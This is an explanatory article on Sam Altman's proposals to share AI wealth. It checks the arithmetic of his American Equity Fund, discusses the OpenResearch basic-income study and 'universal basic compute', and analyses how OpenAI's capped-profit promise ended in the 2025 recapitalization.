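# Sam Altman's "Moore's Law for Everything" and OpenAI's proposals to share AI wealth

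## What did Altman propose in 2021, and do the sums work?

Sam Altman is the chief executive and co-founder of OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Since 2017 he has proposed several plans for giving ordinary people a stake in the wealth he expects AI to create. In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed that the United States tax large companies and land every year and distribute the proceeds to all adult citizens through an "American Equity Fund". He later suggested giving people shares of computing power instead of money, and in 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund of its own. The 2021 plan specifies tax rates, a tax base and a dollar figure, so readers can check its sums.

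Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Altman treats it as a fact about prices, since for decades the same money bought twice the computing power every two years. The "everything" in his title covers housing, education, food and clothing, and he asks the reader to imagine them all halving in price every two years.

The fund had a forerunner in *American Equity*, a blog post Altman published in November 2017. As Quartz reported at the time, he proposed giving every adult citizen a yearly share of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. Payments would start at a few hundred dollars per person and rise to 10–20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled. He modeled the plan on a joint-stock company, with citizens as shareholders. The post discussed funding only in a footnote about taxing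 capital and labor at the same rates. A critic replied in *Re: Sam Altman's American Equity*, on the technology site HackerNoon, that GDP is a method of accounting, so it can't be shared out, and that Altman could have tried the idea at OpenAI first. The 2021 essay at least addresses the first objection by naming things the government could take a share of.

### Why companies and land

Altman expects software that can think and learn to do more and more of the work that people now do, and the price of many kinds of labor to fall toward zero. Goods would get cheaper too, because labor is a large part of what most of them cost. His example is a house that robots build on land the buyer already owns, using solar power and materials from the site. The house would cost little more than the rent of the robots, and that rent would also be low if other robots had made them.

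The same process moves income from workers to owners. Altman explained how in a New York Times interview with Ezra Klein (2021), *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*. Training a powerful model takes enormous capital, he said, but afterwards it might answer a question for a few cents of electricity that once required a lawyer charging $1,000 an hour. Bargaining power then shifts from the lawyer to the model's owner, and a tax system that relies on wages has a shrinking base. Altman concluded that governments should instead tax capital in the form of companies and land, which he thought would hold most future wealth.

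Economists have largely accepted that step. William Gale, a tax specialist at the Brookings Institution, discussed the essay with Altman in a seminar published by the research group GovAI as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Gale thought Altman was "exactly right" that raising more from the income tax now means raising it mostly from labor. Anton Korinek, who hosted the seminar, later co-wrote the main academic treatment of the problem, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). He and Lockwood warn that AI able to do nearly all valuable work may erode taxes on consumption as well as wages. They disagree with Altman about what to tax next. Their summary for Brookings, *The future of tax policy* (2026), calls for a tax system that distinguishes final services from productive investment, which Altman's flat levy on the market value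 of every large company does not do.

In March 2021, Altman predicted that within five years software would read legal documents and give medical advice. Chatbots were doing both for anyone who asked well before March 2026. He expected AI to take decades longer to make new scientific discoveries, which was too cautious. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), that GPT-5 already showed "a glimmer of AI doing new science".

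The economic half of the forecast is harder to judge. AI itself has quickly become cheaper. In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman estimated that the price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year. But as Klein pointed out, people also pay lawyers for protection against being sued, and housing is expensive mainly because of zoning. At the GovAI seminar, Korinek asked Gale to explain Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of labor-heavy services to become more expensive relative to machine-made goods. Gale answered that a haircut takes as long as it did 300 years ago, and that much of health care and education is similar. The essay also contains a tension, because Altman wants housing to follow Moore's law but assumes in his calculations that the land under it doubles in value within a decade.

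### How the fund would work

Companies above a valuation that Altman doesn't specify would owe 2.5% of their market value each year. They would pay by issuing new shares to the fund, so the tax wouldn't use any of their cash. Owners of private land would owe 2.5% of its value each year, in dollars.

The second levy is a land value tax, which taxes the value of land but not the buildings on it. Henry George, an American political economist, made the case for it in the late 1800s. A plot gains value because of what other people do nearby, such as running a train line or opening restaurants, and George thought the public should get that gain back. Many economists like the tax because it doesn't reduce the supply of land.

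Every citizen over 18 would get a yearly payout, part in dollars and part in company shares, to use as they liked. Like much of the coverage, Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2021) presents this as a basic income of $13,500 a year. A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Altman's payout would also be unconditional, but more than half of it would be stock, and it would rise and fall with the market. He thinks this difference matters a great deal. At the GovAI seminar, he said that people given $3,000 in cash resent it when Jeff Bezos gets richer, while people given a share of Amazon are pleased. Gale expected little difference in the short run, but thought shares might do more good over ten or twenty years because people are more likely to save them than cash.

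Altman proposed three rules for the scheme. Nobody could sell, borrow against or pledge future payouts, because the poorest would otherwise sign them away early. A constitutional amendment would limit the rates to a fixed range, to stop voters from repeatedly raising their own payouts. The full 2.5% would apply only once GDP had grown 50% from the day the law passed, with smaller payouts before then.

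The name "American Equity Fund" is slightly misleading, because Altman's sums are based on paying out each year's receipts immediately. Alaska's oil fund, the usual comparison, keeps its capital, invests it and pays residents a dividend from the returns. If Altman's fund kept its shares for ten years, it would own about 22% of every company it taxed. Paying out 4% of that holding a year would give each adult roughly $3,000, compared with $8,500 in shares under Altman's version. The saving version would take nearly four decades to catch up, but it could keep paying if Congress repealed the tax, whereas Altman's payments would stop the same year.

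### The arithmetic

Altman valued US companies at $50 trillion and private land, excluding buildings, at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in a decade and that the tax would reduce their value by 15%, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that raises $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, with $8,500 coming from companies and $5,100 from land. Altman rounds the total to $13,500. Without the doubling, the payout is $6,800, so half of the total depends on the assumed growth.

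The multiplication is correct. The weak point is the 15% figure, which Altman calls "a reasonable assumption" without showing how he derived it.

We can test this with a standard formula, in which the price of an asset equals the yearly income it yields divided by (r − g + t), where r is the return investors require, g is the growth rate of the income and t is a yearly tax on the asset's value. Because the tax recurs every year, buyers pay less for the asset to make up for it. The Berkeley economists Saez and Zucman (2021) used a simple version of the formula in a separate proposal, *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock*. They suggested a 0.2% tax on large companies across the G20 countries, payable, like Altman's, in new shares, and estimated that with a discount rate of 4% it would lower share prices by about 5%. Altman's rate is more than twelve times as high.

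Suppose r − g is 5%, so an untaxed asset sells for twenty times its yearly income. A 2.5% tax raises the divisor to 7.5%, the price falls by a third, and the payout drops to about $10,700. The price would fall by only 15% if r − g were around 14%, but that would require companies and land to sell for seven times their yearly income, which they do not.

| r − g | Fall in asset prices | Payout after a decade's doubling | Payout without growth |
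|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2% | 15% (Altman's figure) | $13,600 | $6,800 |
| 5% | 33% | $10,700 | $5,300 |
| 4% | 38% | $9,800 | $4,900 |
| 2.5% | 50% | $8,000 | $4,000 |

The formula is crude because it assumes that investors expect the tax to last forever and still demand the same return, even though two huge classes of asset now pay less. Relaxing either assumption would shrink the estimated fall, as would the slow phase-in, but each effect would have to be large to bring it from a third down to 15%. Altman adds that prices would recover within a few years. At his own growth rate, recovery would take a little over two years after a 15% fall and nearly six after a fall of one third.

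The $50 trillion may also be too high. Saez and Zucman estimate that the listed shares American households and nonprofits own are worth about 150% of GDP, or roughly $30 trillion, and say the full market is only slightly larger. If we use that smaller base and assume prices fall by a third, the payout after a decade is about $8,000.

Altman gives the $13,500 as a figure for "a decade from now", but the full tax rate would apply only after GDP had grown 50%, which he says last took 13 years. To grow that much in ten years, the economy would have to grow about 4.1% a year instead of the 3.2% implied by his 13 years. He expects AI to produce this faster growth, but if it doesn't, the full payout will take more than a decade to arrive.

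So the payments would be smaller than Altman projected, perhaps by a fifth or two fifths. Even $8,000 a year for every adult would still be an enormous transfer.

### Who would pay

Shareholders would pay through dilution, meaning their percentage of a company falls when it issues new shares to others. If the fund takes 2.5% each year, the original owners keep 97.5% of their stake after one year, about 78% after ten and about half after 27. On Altman's assumptions, stock worth $100 when the tax begins would be worth about $132 a decade later, against $200 without the tax. Saez and Zucman call their own version a gradual "socialization" of corporate wealth, and at 0.2% a year it would take a century to cover roughly a fifth of that wealth.

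Altman's plan would give the shares to citizens, not to the state. Someone who sold nothing for ten years at the full rate would hold about $76,000 of stock. Someone short of money would sell, and the likely buyers are people who already own plenty of stock. The plan could therefore move a great deal of cash each year and leave ownership nearly as concentrated as before, so the argument depends more on Gale's guess about saving than Altman allows. As a transfer, the company tax is clearly progressive. By Saez and Zucman's figures, the top 1% of American adults by income own about 30% of listed shares, so they would bear about 30% of the tax and collect 1% of the payout.

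The land tax is more awkward because it is due in dollars. A household whose land is worth $200,000 would owe $5,000 a year. With one adult receiving Altman's full payout, it would get $5,100 in cash and $8,500 in shares, so the cash would barely cover the tax and nearly all the gain would be in stock. A household with two adults would come out well ahead. A widow on a $400,000 plot would owe $10,000 and have to sell shares each year to pay it, though she would still gain on paper. A single adult would break even with land worth $544,000. In the early years, the tax rates and the payouts would both be smaller.

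The fall in land prices is a separate loss for whoever owns the plot when the law passes. If prices fall by a third, the $200,000 plot is worth $133,000 and the tax on it is about $3,300 a year. Later buyers pay the lower price, which roughly makes up for the tax. The existing owner gets no such compensation and may have a mortgage based on the old price. Altman regards cheaper land as good for society, and it is good for people who own none. But property taxes are already among the most disliked taxes, as Saez and Zucman note, because owners can be rich in land and short of cash.

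### Objections to the design

Altman himself thought the biggest flaw was the incentive for companies to pay money out instead of investing it, but he offered no solution. If a company worth $100 billion returns $20 billion to its shareholders, it becomes an $80 billion company and its yearly tax falls from $2.5 billion to $2 billion. The $20 billion is now in private bank accounts, which the tax doesn't cover. Companies could also lower their tax by financing themselves with debt instead of taxable stock, which Saez and Zucman would address by taxing corporate bonds too.

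At the GovAI seminar, Gale worried that taxing companies and land would lead people to move their money into gold, art and yachts. Altman was content to let them, replying that yachts don't compound in value. He said he had chosen companies and land because the large fortunes of the future will grow there and because both are fairly easy to tax. He would have liked a wealth tax on people but thought it too hard to run, whereas a company has a share price on which to base a tax.

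Many companies are not listed. If the tax covered only listed companies, others would stay private to avoid it. Altman would therefore include private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue and let their tax build up for a limited number of years until they list. Those still private after that would settle in cash. Payment in shares avoids much of the valuation problem, as Saez and Zucman observe of their own tax, because 2.5% of the shares is 2.5% of the company whatever the company is worth. A cash settlement would still require someone to value the company.

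For companies that move abroad, the essay proposes "a simple test" based on the share of revenue they earn in America. Robert Long, in the seminar audience, asked what was simple about it. Altman said that companies already report revenue by region, and that the real answer was a single worldwide rate, which he admitted was probably "a pipe dream". Gale was less worried, because the United States already taxes foreign corporations on what they earn there. Saez and Zucman supply a rule that the essay lacks, under which a country taxes a foreign firm in proportion to its sales there. At Altman's rate, a company with 40% of its sales in America would owe 1% of its value. But they would collect the tax through the corporate income tax, so these firms would not pay in shares. Companies would also gain far more by avoiding a 2.5% tax than a 0.2% one.

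Valuing land apart from buildings is an old problem for followers of George. Altman suggests giving the job to federal assessors or to the local governments that already assess property. If too many sales in a district came in far above or below the official values, the assessors would revalue every other property there. This check is clever but incomplete, because a sale price covers the house and the plot together, and an assessor could get that total right while assigning too much of it to the house. If the split proves impossible, Altman would tax land and buildings together at a lower rate. That would give up the main attraction of a land tax, because people can respond to a tax on buildings by building less.

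He has since put money into the problem by leading a funding round for a start-up that automates valuations for local tax offices, starting with the land, according to Common Ground USA's *ValueBase, backed by Sam Altman's Hydrazine, raises $1.6 million seed round* (2024). One of the start-up's founders, Lars Doucet, is a leading advocate of land taxation. In *Does Georgism Work?*, he set out to test George's ideas against evidence and devoted one part of the series to separate assessment.

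Altman does not address the fact that his proposal would tax company-owned land twice. A retailer worth $10 billion, including $4 billion of land, would issue $250 million of new shares and then owe another $100 million in cash on the land. Deducting land from the company's taxable value would fix this but raise less revenue. It would also reduce the $13,500 payment, since Altman's totals for company value and land value both include this land.

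Klein's objection was political, and Altman conceded most of it. Klein asked how anyone could pass a heavy tax on the owners of capital and land if AI had made them much more powerful. Altman answered that handing out shares transfers power as well as money. Klein pointed out that the power would have to move before the law could pass, and Altman said that this was beyond his expertise and asked Klein what he would do. At the seminar a few months later, Altman told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously but called his economic and policy predictions "probably bad".

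## Why did Altman move from cash to shares of computing power?

Altman was interested in cash payments before he proposed either of his equity plans. In January 2016, when he was president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote a post on its blog, *Basic Income* (2016), advertising for a researcher to give a group of Americans money for five years and study the results. He was "fairly confident" that technology would eliminate enough jobs for some version of basic income to become national policy. He wanted to know whether people would play video games or create things, and whether they would produce more value than they received.

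The job went to Elizabeth Rhodes, who had a doctorate in social work and political science. More than 1,000 people had applied, according to Altman's follow-up post, *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (2016), which also announced a pilot in Oakland. The full study ran from 2020 to 2023 under OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab that Altman founded. The 19th (2024), a news site, called it the largest and most comprehensive study of its kind.

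### What the cash study found

The researchers randomly selected 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked somewhat less. In the September 2025 revision, recipients' income apart from the payments was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Their labor market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut back by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by 29 cents. Most of the freed time went to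 leisure. Recipients didn't find better jobs. They became more interested in starting businesses, but the number who did so didn't increase significantly.

These estimates have changed between drafts. Another version by Vivalt and colleagues gives an income loss of about $2,000. OpenResearch's own summary, *Key Findings*, gives a smaller employment effect of about 2 percentage points in the second and third years. It also shows that employment rose in both groups as the pandemic eased, from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group.

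Recipients spent nearly all the money as it came in. Richardson (2024), in *Sam Altman-Funded Universal Basic Income Experiment*, reported that most of it went on basics such as food, transport and rent. The health results were disappointing. Stress, mental health and reported well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level. More recipients also reported disabilities that limited their work, which Vivalt and colleagues think may reflect more visits to doctors.

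So large cash payments made poor households better off and moderately reduced how much they worked, but didn't transform their careers or health. Smaller payments seem to have even less effect on work. Vivalt and colleagues cite a program in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for nine months and had no significant effect on employment. These results are limited evidence about a world in which AI has replaced most workers, because people in these programs could still find jobs, and those who received the larger payments knew they would stop after three years.

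The published results can't explain why Altman changed his mind in public, because he did so two months before they came out.

### From income to ownership

Early in 2024, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run AI models, would be "the currency of the future", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. That May, the hosts of the All-In podcast asked him about basic income. According to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, he said he still believed that people given money would make good decisions, and that he wasn't a great fan of how government had handled most policies for the poor. But he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might be better. Everyone would get a slice of the capacity running GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research.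 People would then own part of AI's productivity instead of receiving dollars. The technology site TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail.

In February 2025 he was less committed to the idea. *Three Observations* mentions a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth as one of several strange-sounding ideas he was open to, and adds that making AI as cheap as possible might have the same effect. That September, Altman (2025) suggested on his blog that access to AI might eventually count as a human right.

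Altman gave his fullest explanation to the comedian Theo Von in July 2025, on episode #599 of *This Past Weekend*. He described two possible futures. In one, everybody gets a very capable model for free, and using it makes people richer even though they don't own the machines. In the other, AI mostly discovers new medicines and energy sources, and the owners of the computers collect most of the value, so society needs a new way to share it. He was still "kind of excited" about basic income, but thought that living on a dividend from AI would feel bad and might be bad for people, because they need a say in where the future goes. He would rather people have an ownership share that grows over time, which he called "universal basic wealth".

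Altman went further on 29 April 2026 in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, saying that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had (The Most Interesting Thing in AI, *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next*, 2026). Weeks quotes him in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* as preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

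Altman already favored ownership over cash before he proposed sharing computing power. His American Equity Fund would have paid out more in shares than in cash. He added computing power in 2024, and by 2026 the proposals included shares again alongside it. Other AI executives still talk about income. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, suggesting a basic income paid for by taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax.

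Altman's more recent interviews have focused on control. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a few companies or people would end up controlling AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears*). He also admitted that the economy was adapting more slowly than he had expected when GPT-4 came out in 2023. In October he said that his industry had failed to explain why AI's risks were worth taking, and that people heard a promise of a future with no job and no control over their lives (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). An ownership stake is meant to address the fear of losing control as well as the fear of losing work.

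### What a slice of compute would be worth

A slice of computing power that people can resell is worth whatever buyers will pay for it. Someone who could sell her slice for $1,000 gives up that money if she uses the slice herself. Universal basic compute is therefore close to a cash payment whose size depends on the price of compute, minus whatever middlemen charge for buying small lots from billions of people.

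AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Altman gave Von an example with invented numbers, in which the world generates 20 quintillion tokens a year. He would leave 12 quintillion to the ordinary market and divide the other 8 quintillion equally among 8 billion people. He said this would give each person a trillion tokens, but the correct figure is one billion.

If a million tokens sell for $1, each person's billion tokens are worth $1,000 a year, whereas a trillion would have been worth $1 million. If the price also falls tenfold every year, as Altman estimates, the value of the slice depends heavily on whether people are entitled to a fixed number of tokens or a fixed percentage of all tokens produced.

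| Year | Price per million tokens | Fixed billion tokens | Fixed percentage, output grows 5-fold a year | Fixed percentage, output grows 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $0.10 | $100 | $500 | $2,000 |
| 2 | $0.01 | $10 | $250 | $4,000 |

A fixed quantity of tokens is nearly worthless as income after two years, although the tokens can still do as much work. A fixed percentage of computing power behaves like a claim on the providers' revenue, and it gains value only if use grows faster than prices fall. Altman says lower prices lead to "much more use", but he doesn't say how much more.

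The table is harsh on the fixed quantity because the tenfold fall in price applies to a given level of capability, and tokens from the newest model may hold their price much better. A billion tokens a year from the best model at the time would lose value more slowly.

A claim on revenue also differs from a share in a company. Shareholders get what remains after the company has paid for chips, electricity and staff, whereas the holder of a free slice of capacity gets part of sales before any of those costs. This benefits the holder at the expense of whoever runs the data center. Altman predicts in *The Gentle Singularity*, another of his 2025 posts, that the cost of AI will eventually fall to near the cost of the electricity it uses. If he is right and prices fall too, a provider's sales would barely cover its power bill, and it couldn't give away 40% of its output without a subsidy.

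### Who would supply it, and who would pay

Altman didn't tell Von who would pay. If governments bought the tokens at the starting price in the example, they would pay $8 trillion a year, more than the US federal government spends. At ten cents per million tokens, they would pay $800 billion, but each person's share would be worth only $100. In either case, taxpayers would be buying the product that OpenAI and its competitors sell.

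A law could instead make the providers hand over 40% of their capacity, which would be a steep tax paid in tokens. Investors in each new data center would lose 40% of its sales before they had recovered what it cost to build, so they would probably build fewer. The providers could also donate the capacity. OpenAI already does this on a small scale with the free version of ChatGPT, but users can't resell what they get, and the company can change the limits at any time.

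The later versions would include non-Americans, whom the American Equity Fund left out. Including them is fairer if AI takes work from people everywhere, but it makes the plan much harder to carry out. In 2024 Altman was talking about sharing one OpenAI model, but by 2025 he was talking about dividing up the whole world's AI capacity. No government could collect a share of all of it, because it includes Chinese companies' data centers and models that people run on their own machines.

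Altman had already tried one form of worldwide distribution with World, formerly Worldcoin. The project scans people's irises to check that each is a distinct person and gives them cryptocurrency. Altman chairs the company behind it, Tools for Humanity, according to TradingView's *Sam Altman thinks giving everyone ‘a slice of GPT’ could pay for UBI*. World's identity check could help stop anyone from collecting two shares of compute, but its token had fallen to about $0.25 by April 2026, roughly 98% below its 2024 peak of $11.82, according to figures from the cryptocurrency site Coinlive.

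### Is compute better than money?

The case for sharing compute instead of cash is strongest if compute is scarce. In September 2025, Altman imagined that ten gigawatts might be enough either to cure cancer or to tutor every student on Earth, but not both. In an ordinary market, the buyers with the most money would make that choice. If everyone held a share of the capacity, people could pool their tokens for the projects they cared about. A cash payment might not buy them the same access if the price of compute rose sharply. A percentage stake would also let people gain from AI's growth without guessing which company would win.

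But most people need money for things that AI providers don't sell, such as rent. *Three Observations* predicts that many goods will become much cheaper while land may become dramatically more expensive, so a fixed quantity of compute could lose value as rents rose. The recipients in the OpenResearch study spent almost all of their $1,000 a month, and people in their position would presumably sell their compute as soon as they received it. For them, the plan would be a basic income that varied unpredictably, minus a commission on each sale. The benefits of keeping a stake would go mainly to people who didn't need the money right away.

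Compute also can't be stored, so a slice saved for next year is only a provider's promise to supply capacity then. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a permanent percentage would keep its value only if somebody else kept paying for new ones. Altman has proposed no law that would make the provider's promise binding. A provider could offer a weaker model, change the resale rules or close an account, and the holder would have little recourse. Weeks argues that private compute credits could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on a company, and that real redistribution requires legislation and progressive taxes.

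Altman also has an obvious conflict of interest. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* compared him to the farm lobby, which likes welfare programs because they spend money on its products. The comparison fits best if governments buy the compute, and badly if the law takes capacity from providers without paying for it, which would cost OpenAI a great deal. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman expects companies to sell intelligence as a utility, like water or electricity. If an electricity company proposed replacing welfare payments with free electricity, people would find it strange and ask who was paying the company.

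The "collective ownership" that Altman described in April 2026 could avoid some of these problems. A public fund holding shares in many AI companies wouldn't depend on one supplier, and poor people couldn't sell their part of it in the first month. But they also couldn't use their part to run a model or give it to cancer research, and somebody else would have to vote the shares.

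## What happened to OpenAI's promise to cap its investors' profits?

OpenAI promised to share its own wealth two years before Altman published *Moore's Law for Everything*. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits everyone. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computers and staff. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced OpenAI LP, a new company that could take investors' money but stayed under the nonprofit's control. Under what OpenAI called a "capped-profit" structure, investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

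OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. As TechCrunch explained at the time, someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $2 billion. If it earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. The promise therefore mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. OpenAI said such success would produce "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and employees.

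OpenAI added rules to protect the mission. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on payouts to investors. Investors agreed in writing that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their money as a result. But OpenAI wrote that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". The people the cap was supposed to benefit had signed no agreement and had no vote on such an update.

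OpenAI changed the terms of the cap over time. It had expected later investors to accept lower multiples, and it told Fortune (2019) that their caps would differ from the first round's. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, and Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the 100-fold cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, it would exceed 600-fold after ten years. An investor whose stake grew more slowly than 20% a year might never reach the cap.

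By then the cap was close to limiting investors' profits. An investor who bought in at a valuation of $3 billion would have 100 times their investment at $300 billion, ignoring dilution, and OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion by October 2025.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a more general version of the same promise, in which AI companies would pledge in advance to give away a large part of any extreme profits. The paper lists an OpenAI email address for its lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, whom Altman later thanked for reviewing drafts of the 2021 essay.

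The amount a company owed would depend on its profits as a share of world output. It would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. In the paper's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

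The pledge is cheap to sign early because almost no company expects to earn that much. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a company had a 1% chance of reaching this level and would then pay $488 billion every year forever. Using a 10% discount rate, they valued the pledge at about $650 million in 2019, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The usual formula for a perpetual payment gives closer to $1 billion on the same assumptions, which is still small for a company with a real chance of earning trillions. They compared the pledge to stock options, which cost a company little when it grants them and can be worth billions later.

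O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might be better overall for governments to tax such profits than to rely on pledges. But a pledge needs only the company's agreement, and unlike the American Equity Fund, it can pay people in other countries. The paper also discusses how companies might avoid their obligations through loopholes or creative accounting.

The profit cap was stricter than the windfall clause at the highest levels of profit, since the nonprofit would get all of the excess rather than half. But it turned out to share a weakness of all voluntary pledges, in that a company expecting to owe a great deal has a strong reason to renegotiate before the payments begin.

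### How the cap ended

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

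The nonprofit is registered in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states enforce the law on charities. The Markup (2025) reported that critics of the plan feared other start-ups would copy it, starting with a nonprofit's tax advantages and later becoming lucrative businesses. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Former employees asked both states to block the conversion, according to press reports listed in Charity Navigator's *Openai Inc*.

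On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but it still planned to remove the cap on investors' profits. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

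The two states finished their reviews in October, when Delaware issued a statement of no objection and California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and that its safety committee can stop the release of a product. OpenAI also promised to stay in California, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). These conditions don't limit what investors can earn.

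The nonprofit's control over the company may be weaker than it looks. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that this control was "illusory", because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Its board did fire Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days. When the October 2025 deal closed, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that, within a year, at least two directors would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

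### The new terms

The October 2025 recapitalization replaced everyone's capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft received about 27%, worth $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Taylor (2025), who chairs the board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI's risks, but he gave no deadline for spending it.

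The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That would take growth of almost 17% a year and, without further dilution, would value the company at more than $5 trillion. The higher the share price is then, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI describes the size of this possible extra stake only as "significant".

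### Which arrangement is worth more to the nonprofit?

In a simple model, whether the nonprofit gained by exchanging the cap for ordinary shares depends on how much the company yields. Let V be the total that the company ever yields to its owners, and let C be the most that all the investors and employees together could collect under their caps. With the cap, the nonprofit gets nothing until V exceeds C, and then gets V − C. With ordinary shares, it gets 0.26V from the start. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, so V is C divided by 0.74, or about 1.35C. The cap is worth more to the nonprofit only if V exceeds that amount.

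C isn't public. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that it is $1 trillion.

| Total yield (V) | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

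Under the cap, the nonprofit would have kept every dollar beyond the capped amount, and now it keeps 26 cents of each. A fairly small chance of huge success is enough to make the cap worth more to the nonprofit on average. Suppose OpenAI will yield either half or ten times the capped amount. The cap is then worth more if the chance of the larger outcome is above about 2%.

The model leaves out timing and dilution. Under the cap, investors could have collected for decades before the nonprofit received anything, whereas shares have value today. Microsoft (2025) disclosed that it held 27% of OpenAI but would have held 32.5% without the recent funding rounds. The Foundation's percentage will shrink too when the company issues more shares. If it fell to 21%, the break-even point would drop to about 1.27C. But raising money would also have hurt the nonprofit under the old rules, because each new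 investor's capped claim would have increased C.

Critics focus on the bottom row of the table. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. He thought the nonprofit was selling a claim that could be worth trillions if AGI goes well, and that it "shouldn't sell it cheap".

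OpenAI responds to complaints about the 26% by saying that the warrant gives the Foundation more if the company does extremely well. It says the Foundation is "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. But Microsoft had 27% at the closing, so the Foundation could become the largest single owner with only 28%, far below what Mowshowitz considered fair. The warrant also depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so the Foundation would get nothing from it if the price rose twentyfold but fell back below the threshold by then.

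The better argument for the new terms is that they might increase V. OpenAI says that ordinary shares help it raise capital and attract staff, and a company with more of both might grow larger. In the table's example, if the old company would have yielded $2 trillion, the new one would need to yield about $3.8 trillion for the nonprofit to do as well, which is plausible if the cap was keeping investors away. If the old company would have yielded $10 trillion, the new one would need to yield almost $35 trillion.

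Taylor also argues that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Money for defenses against AI-designed diseases, for example, is worth far more before an outbreak than after one. The rising cap that The Economist reported further supports OpenAI's case. If every investor's cap had grown by 20% a year, C would have grown too, making the nonprofit's claim worth less than the 2019 announcement implied.

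So the nonprofit is better off than it would have been under the cap if OpenAI does moderately well or fails slowly, and much worse off if OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in history. Altman's essay is about the second case, in which the cap would have moved most of OpenAI's wealth to a charity without any tax.

### What the Foundation owns and spends

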